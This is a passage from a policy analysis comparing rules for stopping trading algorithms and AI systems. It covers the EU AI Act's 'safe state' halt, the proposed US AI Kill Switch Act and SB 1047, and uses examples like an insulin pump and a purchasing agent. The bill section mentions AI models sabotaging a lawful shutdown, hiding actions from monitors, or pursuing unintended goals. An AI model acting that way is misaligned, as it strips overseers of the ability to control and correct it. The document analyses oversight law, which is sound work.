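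The PRA deals with positions less directly than Article 14 does. It requires firms' plans for malfunctions that stop trading to address both excessive exposure and the risk of failing to meet contractual obligations. Risk managers must carry out these plans as well as write them. The firm with 100 contracts would probably need another way to trade for such a plan to work.

### The US market access rule

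In the United States, the main rule for share trading is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through them. A broker must have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes. Its surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of executed trades.

Knight paid $12 million in 2013 to settle SEC charges that it had broken this rule. Controls that met the rule might have stopped Power Peg's orders within minutes, and trade reports would have helped staff work out what Knight owned. But the rule doesn't require a broker to have a separate way of selling what it has bought by mistake. It also doesn't mention kill switches, which the CFTC's withdrawn proposal for futures would have required.

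### A halt "in a safe state"

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people overseeing an AI system classed as high-risk must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

The Act does not define "safe state". If the term has its engineering meaning, whatever the AI controls must also be safe after the stop, much as ISO 13850 requires for machines.

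The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, gives the example of a smart insulin pump that proposes the wrong dose because of a faulty blood reading. Suppose the pump delivers six units too many before the patient presses stop. Stopping the pump does not counteract the extra insulin. If each unit offsets about 10 grams of carbohydrate, she still needs to eat roughly 60 grams, so the pump should at least sound an alarm.

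Leaving the pump off is also dangerous, because once the excess insulin has worn off, a patient who depends on the pump can become seriously ill within hours. A safer design would disconnect the AI and pause the insulin, but keep enough of the pump working to return later to a simple schedule that her doctor had set in advance.

AESIA's other example is a system that decides applications for public aid. Stopping it prevents further wrong refusals, but the earlier ones still stand, and people with new applications have to wait. Article 14 also requires overseers to be able to "disregard, override or reverse" a system's output, so an official could overturn the refusals after the halt. That doesn't always undo the harm, because a family wrongly refused help with the rent may already have lost its home.

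The European Commission's text limits all these powers to what is "appropriate and proportionate", a phrase that companies and supervisors could easily read differently. A European technical standard on human oversight may settle some of the details, but it was still being developed when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which attributes part of the burden on companies to late technical standards. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry body Leaseurope. The aid system would probably fall under the earlier date and the insulin pump under the later one.

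Neither date will affect the trading firm or the company with the purchasing agent. ESMA notes that the Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, and ordering goods from suppliers isn't on the high-risk list either. The EU reviews the list every year.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the US government order an AI company to shut down a model. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office argued that no law currently guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

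The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions annually.

The Secretary would also have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the model down. Companies that broke the rules could face fines of up to $2 million a day.

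The bill also lists less drastic measures, which the Secretary must consider requiring but does not have to require. They include slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider the risk of a measure disrupting critical infrastructure.

Disabling a capability comes closest to an entry halt, but the model's developer would struggle to impose one because it may not know which of a customer's tools place orders and which cancel them.

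A backup model would need the customer's record of what the halted model had done, or it might place all 12 orders again.

### What an emergency order would do to users

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended behaviour by a model would count if it killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. Sabotaging a lawful shutdown or hiding an action from a monitoring system would also count, even if nobody was hurt. So would a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Incidents during structured testing would not count.

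The order must be proportionate to the incident. It may include any of the four actions that companies must be able to take. That list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary could probably order a company to slow a model down instead. The company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), so a shutdown need not be permanent.

As soon as practicable after an order, the company must, as far as it can, tell users about the order and how it might affect them. The bill does not require notice before the model stops. Suppose an order at 17:20 halts the model behind the purchasing agent, with five purchase orders still free to cancel until 18:00. If the notice arrives at 17:25, the buyer has 35 minutes to cancel them from her own account, but if it arrives the next morning, she has missed the deadline. Thousands of other companies that use the same model could be in the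 same position.

An appeal would come too late to help her. The AI company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary then has five days to decide, so up to a week could pass before the company gets an answer. The order stays in force during that time, and if the Secretary doesn't respond, the request fails. The company can also go to court, but the bill gives users no right to appeal.

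The penalties also give a company little reason to keep a model running for an extra hour while customers finish or cancel their work, since it could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The Secretary could allow that hour in the order, because the action has to be proportionate, but the bill does not require it. An hour for customers to cancel their commitments seems reasonable if the model has only concealed one harmless action from a monitor, but it would be too long if the model is helping an attacker break into hospitals.

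The bill sets no time limit on an emergency order and has no procedure for lifting one apart from the appeals. By contrast, the PRA wants a firm to decide before any emergency who may restart trading.

The U.S. House of Representatives received the bill on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, lists new cosponsors from both parties in September and October but no recorded vote. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the bill raises questions about business continuity. A company that depends on one model would be wise to arrange a backup whether or not the bill passes, because the developer can already switch the model off.

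California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. When shutting a model down, they would have had to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. H.R. 9917 gives a similar duty to the Secretary when writing the rules. A developer acting at the time of the shutdown would know more about who was using the model that day, but would have to weigh the disruption in the middle of an emergency.

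### The texts compared

| Text | What somebody must be able to stop | What it requires for commitments that remain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2017/589, Article 12 | Any or all waiting orders | Silent on positions | In force in the EU and UK |
| Regulation 2017/589, Article 14 | A trading algorithm or system | Another way to manage orders and positions, and no disorderly trading | In force in the EU and UK |
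| PRA statement | Trading or a user's access | A plan for outstanding orders, and plans to reduce risks such as excessive exposure | Supervisory expectation in the UK |
| ESMA briefing | Algorithms, including outsourced ones | Silent on positions left after a kill | Non-binding advice in the EU |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Orders that exceed limits or look like mistakes | Silent | In force in the US |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk AI system | A halt in a safe state, and the ability to reverse the system's output | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
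| AI Kill Switch Act | The largest companies' most expensive AI models | Notice to users. The Secretary must consider backups and critical infrastructure. Silent on users' unfinished work | Bill before the US House |
| SB 1047 | The most expensive AI models | Developers must consider disruption to critical infrastructure. Silent on other commitments | Vetoed in 2024 |
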